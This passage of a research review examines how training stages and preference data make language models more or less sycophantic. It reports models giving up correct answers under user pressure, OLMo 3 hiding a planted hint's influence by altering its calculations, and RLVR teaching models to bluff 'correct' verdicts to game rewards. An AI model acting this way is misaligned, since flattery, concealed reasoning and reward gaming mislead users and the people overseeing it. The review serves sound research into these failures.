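| SmolLM3, mathematics | 66 / 84 | 37 / 48 | 31 / 41 | 25 / 49 |
| SmolLM3, medicine | 66 / 66 | 86 / 86 | 84 / 82 | 80 / 86 |
| OLMo 3, mathematics | 77 / 72 | 47 / 38 | 54 / 40 | 61 / 38 |
| OLMo 3, medicine | 84 / 63 | 87 / 85 | 82 / 77 | 82 / 80 |
| Tülu 3, mathematics | 55 / 67 | 28 / 43 | 23 / 74 | 25 / 62 |
| Tülu 3, medicine | 61 / 61 | 80 / 85 | 70 / 82 | 72 / 85 |

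By the end of SFT, all three models gave up right answers less often than their base models in mathematics, by 27 to 30 points, and more often in medicine, by 3 to 20 points. A model can check an arithmetic claim by redoing the sum, but it has no similar way to check a claim about a disease. Results from one subject therefore don't predict the direction of the change in the other. In SmolLM3, the gain in mathematics came from a mid-training stage before SFT, which cut the rate of giving up right answers to 8%. SFT then raised it to 37%.

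The second numbers help distinguish firmness from good judgement. By the end of SFT, SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 had become firmer in mathematics, giving up fewer right answers but also correcting fewer wrong ones. DPO then changed Tülu 3 more usefully. It gave up slightly fewer right answers and corrected far more wrong ones (74%, up from 43%), and it also became somewhat more selective in medicine.

OLMo 3 moved the other way. By its final stage, it gave up 61% of its right answers in mathematics and corrected only 38% of its wrong ones, so on average disputing its mathematics answers did more harm than good. Pooling the results for mathematics and medicine hides this, because most of its right answers were in mathematics and most of its wrong ones were in medicine. The pooled rates are 68% for right answers and 72% for wrong ones, which looks like mildly good judgement, even though OLMo 3 was worse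 at telling right answers from wrong ones within each subject.

These comparisons, like all tests of this kind, are weakened because the questions a model gets wrong change from stage to stage, and the mistakes that remain after SFT may be on harder problems. DPO could also have widened Tülu 3's margins on right answers without making it better at following an argument. Even so, given the sizes of the changes, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 are unlikely to have responded to preference training in the same way.

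### Scoring the training data

Yang and colleagues also looked for the data responsible. They took 450 questions in which a user states an opinion and recorded each model's internal activity on an answer that agreed with the user and on one that disagreed. The average difference between the two gives a direction in the model's internal space. They then measured how strongly samples of the training data activated this direction.

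SFT and preference data had similar average sycophancy scores in SmolLM3. Preference data scored somewhat higher in OLMo 3, and SFT data scored higher in Tülu 3. In all three families, the four highest-scoring datasets were SFT datasets. Since models see many more examples in SFT than in preference training, Yang and colleagues infer that most exposure to sycophantic data happens during SFT.

However, the direction seems to capture something broader than sycophancy. A typical example from OLMo 3's highest-scoring dataset is a mathematics problem about a farmer who doubts a news report and weighs his own cows. A typical example from Tülu 3's highest-scoring dataset is about the cost of taking three children to a swimming pool. Neither answer flatters anyone. Yang and colleagues note that high-scoring examples tend to mention named people and use cheerful words, so the measure may partly detect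 friendly prose about individuals.

In a test on 20 prompts that invited agreement, adding the direction to the models' internal activity raised sycophancy on a 100-point scale by 26.5 points for SmolLM3 and 20 for Tülu 3, but by only 0.8 for OLMo 3, which is indistinguishable from zero. Using a different layer in OLMo 3 gave a rise of 7 points. For Tülu 3, the ranking of datasets also depended heavily on the checkpoint used to compute it. The rankings from the base and final models correlated at only 0.18.

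Comparing average scores is also a poor guide to what preference training teaches, since the DPO loss rewards only what distinguishes preferred answers from rejected ones. By this measure, the preference data favoured the direction in all three families, because preferred answers activated it more than rejected ones did. For SmolLM3, this difference was as large as the amount by which the SFT data exceeded the average training example, yet the model's sycophancy scores did not rise in preference training.

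Yang and colleagues say that the scores are suggestive but do not establish a cause. They add that other companies' finished models wrote much of the SFT data. If those models had become sycophantic through their own preference training, the new model could have learned sycophancy from that data, and raters' preferences would still be the original source.

### Yielding that starts before post-training

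Huang and Cai followed training at much finer intervals, using 741 checkpoints (504 from pretraining) from 30 lines of models. Early in OLMo 3 7B's mid-training, the rate at which the model gave in to a stated opinion on moral questions rose within 2,000 steps from 24 to 59 percentage points above the neutral rate.

Of that 35-point jump, 21 points came from more flips after an opposing opinion, where the rate rose from about 70% to 91%. The other 14 came from greater steadiness, as the flip rate after a neutral remark fell from 46% to about 32%. The model had started to treat the planted verdict as its own answer, but it also gave that verdict up more often when a user disagreed.

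Capitulation to bare challenges rose from roughly zero to 17 points about 2,000 steps later. Deference to an opinion in a single prompt hardly changed throughout. This timing fits the distinction Yao and colleagues draw between the two behaviours, although capitulation began before official post-training. OLMo 3 was first trained on large amounts of instruction data during mid-training, so exposure to conversations between users and assistants may matter more than what the developer calls the stage.

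Other models support this idea only in part. Apertus 8B capitulated little until SFT, when its capitulation rose from 10 to 27 points, but its pretraining data already included some instruction-style text. K2-Horizon 3.7B capitulated at its first published checkpoint and showed no clear trend over 53 checkpoints. OLMo 3's mid-training also added new mathematics and code. Huang and Cai therefore report when each change happened but do not claim to have found its cause.

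In tests by Yang and colleagues, mid-training on reasoning examples moved two kinds of sycophancy in SmolLM3 in opposite directions. The share of right answers the model gave up fell from 66% to 25%, but its agreement with users' opinions rose from 71% to 96%, so the reasoning practice evidently did not make it more independent in general. SFT then raised the share of right answers it gave up to 53%.

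The internal basis for sycophancy may appear even earlier. Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) traced the directions associated with different personas through the pretraining of OLMo 3 and Apertus. According to Yao and colleagues' summary, a sycophancy direction appeared very early in OLMo 3 and remained unchanged in the tuned model. Huang and Cai add that directions found early in pretraining could still steer the tuned models. But a direction that can make a model sycophantic isn't necessarily active in ordinary use, which may be why Apertus capitulated so little before SFT.

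### Which questions a model yields on

Two models can have the same flip rate but yield to pressure on different questions. Huang and Cai recorded how strongly pressure affected the answer to each of 240 questions, then tested how well the pattern in an earlier checkpoint predicted the pattern in the released model.

Some questions flip easily even without pressure, and this could make two unrelated patterns look alike. The researchers therefore fitted two predictions. One used only the earlier checkpoint's answers without pressure, and the other also used its responses to pressure. With $E_0$ and $E_1$ as the squared errors of the two predictions on questions left out of the fitting, their score is

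$$I=1-\frac{E_1}{E_0}.$$

A score of 0 means that the earlier checkpoint's responses to pressure don't improve the prediction, and a score of 1 means that the prediction is perfect. The last column of the table uses a *sibling*, a model trained from the same base with a different post-training recipe.

| Released model | Base | Own SFT | Own DPO | Best sibling |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.19 |
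| Tülu 3 70B | −0.01 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.14 |
| OLMo 3 32B Instruct | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.17 |

Across 29 lines of models, the median score for the base model was 0.03. A base model may yield a great deal, but the questions on which it yields most do little to predict where its tuned version will yield.

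Meta's Instruct model and Hermes 3 both come from Llama 3.1 8B, but they reacted very differently to an opposing opinion on the story about peanut cookies. The opinion raised the chance that Hermes 3 would abandon its verdict from 12% to 94%, but raised the chance for Meta's model only from 49% to 60%.

These results qualify the conclusion that preference training plays a minor role. In Tülu 3 8B and both OLMo 3 Instruct models, the SFT checkpoint explained less than half of what remained to be predicted, while the DPO checkpoint explained most of it. DPO must have changed where these models yield, even if it hardly changed how often. Average scores like those in the study by Yang and colleagues can't show such a change.

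The DPO checkpoint's scores are high partly because little training follows it. OLMo 2 32B instead acquired most of its final pattern during RLVR. Reinforcement learning doesn't always replace the base model's pattern, though. OLMo 3's RL-Zero models, which skip SFT and preference training, kept more of it, with scores from 0.33 to 0.94 on a combined measure of 13 kinds of pressure.

Testers can use this result directly. For Tülu 3 70B, Huang and Cai used other models to try to identify the 20% of questions on which the released model was most sensitive to pressure. Of the questions picked using the model's own DPO checkpoint, 90% were correct, compared with 50% for a sibling model and 20% for random choice. Picking the questions whose answers flipped most without pressure found none of the sensitive ones.

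### Why the same base models look firm and pliable

The studies' results conflict most strikingly for base models, which gave up 59 to 78% of their right answers in the tests by Yang and colleagues but mostly kept them under the bare challenges that Yao and colleagues used.

Wording explains much of this. Every rebuttal in SycEval names a rival answer, and half of them arrive before the question, so its score combines deference with capitulation. When Yao and colleagues had the user name an alternative, Llama 3.1's base model switched to it on about half of the questions at every level of margin. Yang and colleagues, using comparable wording, report a roughly similar 59% for the same base model.

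The prompt for base models in SycEval also ends with the words "Revised Answer:" when the rebuttal follows the model's answer. A model trained to continue documents is likely to write something new after this label, because revisions rarely repeat the original. The tuned models received their normal chat format without the label. This difference may inflate the base models' scores relative to the tuned models' scores, which could account for some of the apparent drop between the base and SFT checkpoints.

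How the studies scored answers also matters. Yao and colleagues looked at one answer letter, while Yang and colleagues let the model write up to 756 tokens and had another model grade the result. In an open-ended mathematics problem, any new mistake counts as giving way, even if the model never adopts the user's answer. SycEval has no neutral follow-up to measure how often a base model would get the same problem wrong on a second attempt.

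Filtering probably has the opposite effect. Neither study counts an incoherent second reply as giving way, which makes base models look steadier.

Huang and Cai found that OLMo 3's base model capitulated to bare challenges. This seems to conflict with Yao and colleagues' findings, possibly because Huang and Cai's questions have only two possible verdicts. If an act is either wrong or acceptable, "I don't think your answer is right" identifies the user's preferred answer as clearly as stating it would. This would also explain why the base models that Yao and colleagues tested were less steady on two-option questions. Huang and Cai also planted the verdicts, which matters because OLMo 3 would not itself have given some of the ones it abandoned.

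Llama 3.1's 8-billion-parameter base model gave way about half the time in two studies, but in Huang and Cai's factual test, an opposing opinion raised its flip rate by only 6 points. The difference is unexplained, though copying could be part of the reason. When a user writes "I think the answer is B", a model that repeats the last letter it saw will appear to defer. Huang and Cai average two wordings of each opinion, such as "this was acceptable" and "this was not wrong". A model that only copied the verdict word would switch after the first and keep its planted verdict after the second, giving an average flip rate of about 50%. Copying could therefore explain a rise as small as 6 points only if the model also abandoned its planted verdict often after a neutral remark. Testing the same base model with both wordings, its own answers and a neutral control could show why the results differ.

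The studies are compatible with a narrower conclusion than any of their main claims. Many base models adopt an answer that someone names, partly by copying it, but largely ignore an objection that doesn't name another answer. Small tuned models back down in both cases.

### Opposite trends after SFT

The stage studies agree most on what happens after SFT, including that it depends on the recipe. Tülu 3 capitulated less after DPO in both studies that tested it stage by stage. Yao and colleagues saw the drop at every level of margin, and in SycEval the rate fell from 51% to 45%. One study used a bare challenge and the other an argued rebuttal, so the two tests are unlikely to share the same flaw.

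The OLMo models moved the other way on factual questions. OLMo 2 capitulated more after each stage of post-training, and OLMo 3's SycEval score rose at both the DPO and RLVR stages. Blank and colleagues found a much larger jump at OLMo 3's DPO stage, from 12% to 32%. On moral questions, however, Huang and Cai found that OLMo 3 7B Instruct capitulated less than its base model.

A single stage can also reduce one form of sycophancy while increasing another. Tülu 3's DPO training made the model give up fewer right answers, but it raised agreement with users' opinions from 85% to 92%.

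The source of the misleading answer also matters. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Dhoot planted wrong answers in what looked like a question's metadata and tested OLMo 3 on 100 questions that its base model could often answer. The base model followed the hint in about one attempt in ten. The rate nearly doubled after SFT, then fell after DPO and was lowest after RLVR, while OLMo 3's SycEval score rose over the same two stages. Evidently, further training can make a model less likely to follow a planted answer even as it becomes more likely to give in to a user.

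Dhoot also checked whether the model's written reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. After SFT, 43% of the answers that followed the hint concealed its influence, often because the reasoning drifted vaguely towards the planted answer. In many others, the model worked out the right answer, noted the mismatch and gave the planted answer anyway. After DPO, more than half concealed the influence, and the model often altered a calculation or redefined the question so that the planted answer appeared to follow. A reader could easily mistake such a concession for a well-reasoned change of mind. The base model concealed the influence most often, but mainly because its reasoning was missing, repetitive or written after the answer.

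All of these studies test only one training run per recipe, so their error bars show how much the results might vary across different questions, but not across repeated runs of the same training. Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 show opposite trends even though both went through DPO. The use of DPO alone therefore can't explain the difference, and the checkpoints alone can't identify what caused it.

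## Experiments that vary the amount and source of preference data

DPO made OLMo 3 abandon more of its correct answers and Tülu 3 abandon fewer, and the published checkpoints can't show why. To find out, Blank and colleagues reran the preference training. They started each run from a finished SFT model and changed the number of preference pairs, the models that wrote the answers, or the training objective. Their experiments are the most direct test so far of whether more preference training makes a model easier to talk out of a correct answer.

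### More pairs, more capitulation

The test uses 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU that all 49 models in the study answered correctly. The questions are easy, since even a model with 0.6 billion parameters got them right. After the model answers, a user objects in one of 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to "I checked the textbook and your answer is wrong." None of the objections names another answer. The capitulation rate is the share of correct answers the model gives up, averaged over the 11 objections. OLMo 3 7B's rate was 12.5% after SFT, 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% after RLVR.

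OLMo 3's developers used about 260,000 preference pairs. They made nearly half of these by *delta learning*, in which a strong model (Qwen3-32B) writes every preferred answer and a weak one (Qwen3-0.6B) writes every rejected answer. For most of the others, GPT-4.1 selected better and worse answers from a pool of 23 models. To vary the amount of training, Blank and colleagues drew random samples of the delta-learning pairs and trained for one pass over each sample.

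| Delta-learning pairs | Correct answers given up (%) |
|---:|---:|
| 0 (SFT model) | 12.5 |
| 10,000 | 14.3 |
| 20,000 | 17.9 |
| 50,000 | 27.3 |
| 75,000 | 31.1 |
| 100,000 | 33.0 |
| 125,000 (all) | 38.1 |

A power law with an exponent of about 0.38 fits these rates well, so doubling the number of pairs multiplies the rate by about 1.3. The law can't hold below about 7,000 pairs, where it predicts a lower rate than the SFT model's. The share of pairs on which the model favoured the preferred answer followed a similar curve, so capitulation grew as the model got better at the task DPO trained it on.

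About 75,000 preference pairs were enough to match the official DPO checkpoint's rate, and the rate kept rising with more pairs. For the full delta-learning set, the paper gives 35% in its main text and 38.1% in its appendix, both above the official checkpoint's rate.

The starting model, the writers and the objective stayed the same throughout, so this is good evidence that more preference training can cause more capitulation. Each run made a single pass through its data, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more distinct pairs from the effect of more training steps. Separating them would require training on a small sample several times.

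Adding data of a different kind had the opposite effect. The official checkpoint, trained on all 260,000 pairs, gave up fewer answers than the model trained on the 125,000 delta-learning pairs alone. Training only on the pairs that GPT-4.1 had selected gave a rate of 21.1%. A prediction based only on the number of pairs would have put the models in the wrong order.

The result also depends on how the objection is worded. Under one of the 11 objections, OLMo 3 gave up no answers at any stage, so it wasn't changing its answers just because someone had asked again. Under another, it gave up 65% of its answers after SFT and 92% after DPO. When Blank and colleagues had the user name a wrong answer, the SFT model already gave way 97.5% of the time and the DPO model 96.7%. A study that used only objections of this kind would have found that DPO made almost no difference.

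### Who wrote the answers

Blank and colleagues next kept the delta-learning prompts but replaced the writers with nine models from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families. They always paired two models from the same family, and they trained 15 new students. The table shows four of the pairings, each in both directions, with each writer's own capitulation rate in brackets.

| Wrote the preferred answers | Wrote the rejected answers | Student's rate (%) |
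|---|---|---:|
| Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1 |
| Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (44.9%) | Llama 3.2 1B (24.2%) | 22.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B (24.2%) | Llama 3.1 8B (44.9%) | 5.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | 17.9 |
| OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | 11.9 |
| Qwen3 14B (5.3%) | Qwen3 4B (6.7%) | 24.5 |
| Qwen3 4B (6.7%) | Qwen3 14B (5.3%) | 6.6 |

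How often a student gave way depended on both writers, not just the writer of the preferred answers. In the first row, the student gave way nearly three times as often as the preferred writer, Qwen3 32B. In the fourth, the preferred writer gave way 24% of the time, but the student's rate fell to 5% because the rejected writer gave way even more often. Across all the students, the logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the student's rate ($R^2=0.76$).

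The DPO loss explains why the contrast between the writers matters. Suppose model $C$ writes every preferred answer and model $R$ every rejected one, with probabilities $p_C(y)$ and $p_R(y)$ of writing a given answer $y$. If someone sees two answers $y$ and $y'$ to the same prompt without their labels, the odds that $y$ is the preferred one are

$$\frac{p_C(y)\,p_R(y')}{p_R(y)\,p_C(y')}.$$

DPO fits the logarithm of these odds with $\beta[g(y)-g(y')]$, where $g$ is the change in the student's log-probability since SFT. The fit is exact when $\beta g(y)$ equals $\log[p_C(y)/p_R(y)]$ plus a constant for each prompt, so the ideal student is

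$$\pi_\theta(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left[\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}\right]^{1/\beta}.$$

An answer becomes more likely if $C$ writes it more often than $R$ does, whatever its merits. Now suppose the same tilt carries over to a conversation in which a user objects, and that $C$ gives way there at rate $s_C$ and $R$ at rate $s_R$. The student's odds of giving way are then multiplied by

$$\left[\frac{s_C\,(1-s_R)}{s_R\,(1-s_C)}\right]^{1/\beta}\approx\left(\frac{s_C}{s_R}\right)^{1/\beta}\quad\text{when both rates are small.}$$

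This is why Blank and colleagues use $\log(s_C/s_R)$ as their predictor. But the predictor depends heavily on the assumption that the tilt carries over from ordinary requests to disputes, which the loss alone doesn't guarantee. Only 4% of the official preference data has more than one turn, so the student gets very few examples of how either writer responds when challenged.

Swapping the labels is a further check, because it inverts the ratio and so should divide the odds of giving way by the same factor by which the original labels multiplied them. But the original labels multiplied the odds by about 4, while the swapped labels divided them by about 24. These factors are rough, since the rates are averages over 11 objections. The swapped run also trained the student to prefer the answers of a very weak model. Its MMLU accuracy fell from 56% to 39%, partly because many of its answers reached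 the length limit before they gave a letter. Although this student seldom seemed to give way to the objections, it adopted a wrong answer 82% of the time when a user named one.

Across the 16 published pairings, the log-ratio of the writers' parameter counts predicts the students' behaviour about as well as the writers' sycophancy does, with an $R^2$ of roughly 0.8. The larger writer is usually also the more sycophantic one, but in the last four rows of the table it is the less sycophantic one. With OLMo 2, the student gave way more when the preferred writer was the smaller, more sycophantic model, as the sycophancy ratio predicts, but with Qwen3 it gave way far more when the preferred writer was the larger, slightly less sycophantic model, as size predicts. The students may therefore be learning some other difference between strong and weak models' answers. In either case, the source of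 the answers changed the outcome more than any change in their number did.

The Tülu 3 results fit this conclusion. Its official preference data came from a judged pool like the second half of OLMo 3's, and capitulation fell from 11.4% after SFT to 7.0% after DPO. When Blank and colleagues kept Tülu 3's SFT model and preference prompts but had Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B write the answers, the rate after DPO was 27.0%. Training the same SFT model on OLMo 3's preference data gave 28.6%. The opposite trends in the two families therefore probably come largely from which models wrote the answers.

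Even here, the two retrained Tülu 3 models became more sycophantic in response to only one kind of objection. They retreated from their answers more readily, but when the user named a wrong answer, they adopted it about 60% of the time, down from 71% after SFT.

### Contrast and imitation

Training on the preferred answers alone had a smaller effect than DPO, as expected if the contrast between preferred and rejected answers is what matters. Blank and colleagues gave OLMo 3's SFT model more supervised training on the preferred answers from the official data, and capitulation rose to 21.3%, an increase less than half as large as under DPO. The supervised run used a learning rate five times as high, so a weaker update is unlikely to explain the difference.

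Six other objectives that use both good and bad answers raised the rate at least as much as DPO did. The results were 32.4% for APO-Zero, 33.6% for KTO, 39.2% for SimPO, 42.4% for IPO, 44.1% for ORPO and 44.5% for APO-Down. The APO-Down figure is unreliable because nearly half of that model's second replies contained no readable answer. KTO needs only answers marked as good or bad, not matched pairs, so the effect doesn't depend on the exact form of the DPO loss.

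### Searching for the responsible examples

Blank and colleagues first searched the whole dataset for conversations in which a user disputes a fact, and found 11. In those, both answers did what the user asked and differed only in quality. The search therefore did not find pairs that teach capitulation, which a developer could have deleted.

They also tested the explanation, formalised by Shapira and colleagues, that preference data favour agreement with the user. Claude Sonnet 5 scored how far each answer endorsed the user's position. About 6% of preferred answers endorsed it, as did about 6% of rejected answers. When exactly one of the two answers endorsed a false claim, it was the preferred one only 10.6% of the time, compared with 87.3% when the claim was true. By that theory, this dataset should have made OLMo 3 less likely to endorse falsehoods. The theory may still hold for other datasets,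 but it can't explain the rise here.

Automatic filters did no better. One method compares the change that DPO made in the model's internal activity with the difference between the two answers in each pair, then removes the pairs that match most closely. In earlier work, removing 30,000 pairs this way had reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63%, but removing even 60,000 had little effect on capitulation in OLMo 3.

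A second method, logit-linear selection, selects preference pairs that push a model in the same direction as a chosen system prompt. Here the prompt told the model that it yields to social pressure and changes its answer when someone disputes it. With OLMo 3's own training settings, a student trained on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs capitulated no more than one trained on 25,000 random pairs. On an older preference dataset, the same method did find pairs that increased capitulation.

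Although the failed search doesn't prove that there was nothing to find, random samples of the data produced a steadily growing effect, as one would expect if nearly every pair contributed a little. Blank and colleagues therefore recommend choosing writers with similar levels of sycophancy, for instance by having a judge select answers from a large pool, instead of trying to clean the data afterwards.

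These experiments cover only cases where a model gives up a correct answer. They don't test whether the students that gave way more often also became readier to accept valid corrections. The results don't include margins either, so DPO could have weakened OLMo 3's preference for its first answer, increased its response to objections, or both.

### Training a model to take one side

Preference training can also make a model's position harder to change. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models to favour one side of everyday choices on which reasonable people differ, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. The questions come from a set of 2,953 covering six cultural values, including individualism against collectivism. For each value, the researchers trained two copies of the model, one to favour each side, and tested both on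 questions they had not seen.

They measured which option the model chose by default and whether an instruction could override that choice. A question counts as *steerable* only if the model picks the individualist option when told to answer as an individualist and the collectivist option when told to answer as a collectivist. They also asked the model to answer in its own words, and another model rated those answers from 1 to 7, where 4 is balanced. The table shows the effect of supervised training on Llama 3.1.

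| Training updates | Steerable questions (%) | Written answers with no instruction (7 = trained side) | Written answers when told to take the other side (7 = other side) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 88 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| 48 | 27 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| 1,314 | 0.7 | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| End of training | 0.9 | 6.1 | 5.1 |

By the end of training, the model chose the trained side on every multiple-choice question by default, and on almost every question when told to choose the other side. Its written answers changed much less. Even after 1,314 updates, they leaned slightly towards the other side when the model was asked to take that side.

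The strength of preference training separately affected how steerable the model was. Dierking and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO at several strengths, and at every one the model almost always chose the trained side by default. But more than 80% of questions stayed steerable at the weakest setting ($\beta=2$), compared with less than 25% at the strongest ($\beta=0.05$). Checking only the default answers would not have revealed this difference.

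RLHF gave less consistent results. On multiple-choice questions, steerability fell over training at every setting, and faster when the penalty for drifting from the original model was weak. In written answers, the drop in steerability depended on the length of training rather than the strength of the penalty, and the models under the heaviest penalties ended up among the least steerable. The multiple-choice figures are less reliable here, because the RLHF models put on average only 13 to 41% of their probability on the two permitted letters.

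Dierking and colleagues also varied how much the simulated raters agreed. At the strongest setting, models chose the trained side about as often when 75% of the preference labels favoured it (93%) as when all of them did (92%). With a 55% majority, they still chose it 70% of the time. Most of this effect comes from the reward model, which had learned to score the majority's answer higher on nearly every question when the split was 75 to 25. Shapira and colleagues describe the same kind of amplification for agreement with false claims.

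These runs are deliberately extreme, since ordinary post-training doesn't reward one side of a single question thousands of times. On political survey questions, similar training lowered Llama's steerability from an already low 46% to 31%. Dierking and colleagues also cite a study of ordinary instruction tuning by Goyal and colleagues, in which models first relied more on supplied information that contradicted what they had memorised, then less as the tuning continued. So the amount of tuning can matter even without one-sided data.

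### Following a view and weighing it

A model can lose steerability without becoming closed-minded. An open-minded model responds to the quality of reasons, but the steering prompts only name a viewpoint and tell the model to answer from it, without giving any argument for it. A model that refuses to answer as a collectivist might still correct its arithmetic when a user points out an error, and one that adopts any view on request may be no better at telling a good argument from a bad one.

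Dierking and colleagues also asked models which of two answers expressed a described viewpoint, without asking them to adopt it. Llama's success fell from 76% of questions to 11%, almost in parallel with its steerability. This measure comes closer than the others to what a fair hearing requires, because a model that can no longer identify what the other side would say can hardly weigh that side's case.

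The test may overstate that loss. It offers the same two options as in training, and a question counts only if the model identifies both sides correctly. A model that overwhelmingly preferred the trained option would pick it whatever the question was, and would score zero even if it had forgotten nothing. The model could still argue for the other side to some extent in its written answers, which supports this explanation.

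Llama recovered easily after further training on only the identification questions. It identified both sides 94% of the time and became steerable on 95% of questions, though it still chose the trained side by default 90% of the time. Similar wording in the identification and steering prompts may explain part of the gain in steerability, but the underlying knowledge had evidently survived. The result also shows that a model can keep a strong default opinion and still express the opposing view when asked.

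The capitulation and steerability experiments are consistent with each other, since in both, more training had a larger effect in a direction set by the data. One-sided training rewards the same position whatever the prompt asks for, which plausibly widens the margin in that position's favor until an instruction can no longer overcome it. Delta learning rewards one writer's habits over another's, and with most pairs of writers the rewarded habits included backing down.

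### Longer reinforcement learning

*From Preference Data to Personalization* reports a similar pattern in reinforcement-learning runs that each emphasised or suppressed one of 20 values. The researchers picked these values because they expected them to reward agreement. A language model judged the answers using a written guide, and the guide for "social harmony" rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was wrong. After 10 steps, models trained to emphasise a value agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than models trained to suppress one. The gap was 1.07 points after 250 steps, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000. With 20 values chosen at random, the gaps went in both directions.

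Those rewards came from a judge's opinion, whereas RLVR rewards answers that a program can check. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) shows that RLVR can still teach a model to bluff. In one of the paper's tasks, a model has to say whether a program is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the program fails, and it receives a reward $r$ if a check confirms the failure. If it answers "correct", it automatically receives a smaller reward $b$, because no test can confirm that verdict.

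Suppose the model finds a working counterexample in a fraction $p$ of its attempts on buggy programs. An honest attempt then earns $pr$ on average, while calling a buggy program correct always earns $b$. Honesty should survive if

$$\frac{pr}{b}>1.$$

One of the models had $p=0.735$ before training, so the reward for a valid counterexample had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for "correct". Across seven versions of the experiment, which also included logic problems and school mathematics, no run that started above the threshold ended with the model bluffing most of the time.

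The number of training steps also mattered, and its effect changed direction during training. Just above the threshold, honesty first fell, nearly to zero in the programming task, and then recovered. Early in training, the programs that are correct push the model towards answering "correct" overall, and this push fades as the model settles its answers on those programs. Just below the threshold, a run could still recover if practice improved the model's attempts quickly enough. In a logic task at $pr/b=0.95$, four such runs dipped and then climbed back to between 68% and 85% honest answers within 160 steps. When the researchers rewarded honest verdicts at random, with the same average reward at the start but no benefit from improving, every run below the threshold collapsed. Evaluating a model during the dip would therefore suggest that RLVR destroys honesty, even though the opposite might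 seem true 100 steps later.

Rewarding "buggy" verdicts too heavily also did harm. At $pr/b=3$, two code models called about half of the correct programs buggy. A reward that makes a model find fault more often does not necessarily make it better at telling good work from bad.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested unsupported verdicts, without anyone arguing with their models. There is less evidence on how RLVR affects models in disputes. In tests by Blank and colleagues, the RLVR stage raised capitulation in OLMo 3 and lowered it in Tülu 3, by less than 2 points in each case. Yao and colleagues cite SYCON Bench, a comparison of 17 models in which alignment tuning increased sycophancy and training for reasoning strengthened resistance to pressure. However, comparing finished models leaves many other differences uncontrolled.

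Huang and Cai provide limited evidence that the kind of RLVR task matters. They used the base model's responses to pressure to predict which questions OLMo 3's RL-Zero models would yield on. The predictions scored 0.94 (1 is perfect) for the model trained on mathematics and 0.91 for the one trained on code, but 0.33 for the one trained on following instructions. Training on following instructions therefore changed which questions the model yielded on much more than training on mathematics or code did. None of these studies compares how versions of one model trained with different amounts of RLVR respond when a user argues with them.

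### An earlier checkpoint for philosophy

*The best model for philosophy and conceptual research may be an intermediate training checkpoint* (2026), an essay on the blog Inspecting Intelligence, hypothesizes that heavy RLVR may make models worse at open-ended thinking. If so, it argues, a checkpoint from earlier in training could be better at philosophy than the released model, and developers should preserve it and give safety researchers access. The essay notes that apparently no one has built an evaluation to test this.

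It gives three reasons. RLVR may narrow the range of ideas a model produces. It may also teach the model to stop admitting uncertainty, since "I don't know" usually gets the same zero reward as a wrong answer. And it may make the model's writing formulaic and compressed in ways that hide imprecision. The second reason is the most relevant to argument. In philosophy the best reply is often that the question rests on a mistake or that nobody knows the answer, and a model trained on problems with one checkable answer gets little practice giving such replies.

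The evidence for narrowing comes mostly from mathematics and code. Models trained with RLVR do better than their base models on a single attempt, but in some studies the base models solve more problems when allowed many attempts. Other groups dispute this and report that longer, better-controlled training expands what a model can solve. For overconfidence, the essay cites OpenAI's finding that o3 fabricated answers to 33% of factual questions about people, compared with 16% for its predecessor, o1, though this too compares finished products.

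The essay also gives three reasons to doubt its proposal. Philosophy requires a model to keep a long argument coherent and check each step, and RLVR trains those skills. The lost variety may only be suppressed, so sampling many answers could recover it, much as a little extra training restored Llama's steerability. A checkpoint from before RLVR may still be influenced by it, because developers often use reasoning written by earlier RLVR models as example answers for SFT.

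The work on bluffing suggests that the amount of RLVR may matter less than how it treats uncertainty. Bottman and Oblomkov ran an experiment that gave "I don't know" a fixed reward on school mathematics problems. In that setup, if abstaining earns more than an attempted answer does on average, the model learns to abstain, even from questions it can often answer. If abstaining earns nothing, as the essay assumes, guessing is never worse than abstaining. More training steps would strengthen abstention in the first case and guessing in the second.

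The essay suggests testing the hypothesis with questions that contain a false premise, such as why Gödel proved that arithmetic is inconsistent (he did not), and having trained philosophers grade both the reasoning and the conclusion. Putting such questions to checkpoints saved throughout a single RLVR run would show whether the model challenges false premises less often as training continues. Giving the same checkpoints valid and invalid objections to their answers would show whether a loss of doubt also makes the model worse at recognising when to concede.

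## Training models to argue and to weigh arguments

A developer can also train this skill directly, by rewarding a model for conceding when the other side is right and holding its ground when the other side is wrong. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal did this in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024), using training data from arguments between models. They call their method persuasion-balanced training.

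### Preference pairs from branching arguments

Two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, first answer a trivia question separately. (A model that saw the other's answer first generally adopted it.) They then alternate as persuader and listener, for at most four turns including the first answers. The persuader writes a logical reply, an emotional one and one that claims credibility. The listener writes two replies, one with instructions to be receptive and one with instructions to resist. Each reply starts its own branch, so one question produces a tree of possible conversations. A branch ends early if the models agree.

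Each reply $y$ then gets a score,

$$s(y)=\text{correct}(y)+\sum_{y'\in c(y)}s(y'),$$

where $\text{correct}(y)$ is 1 if the reply gives the right answer and 0 otherwise, and $c(y)$ is the set of replies that directly follow it. A reply that only says "I disagree" can therefore earn a high score if right answers come later in its branch.

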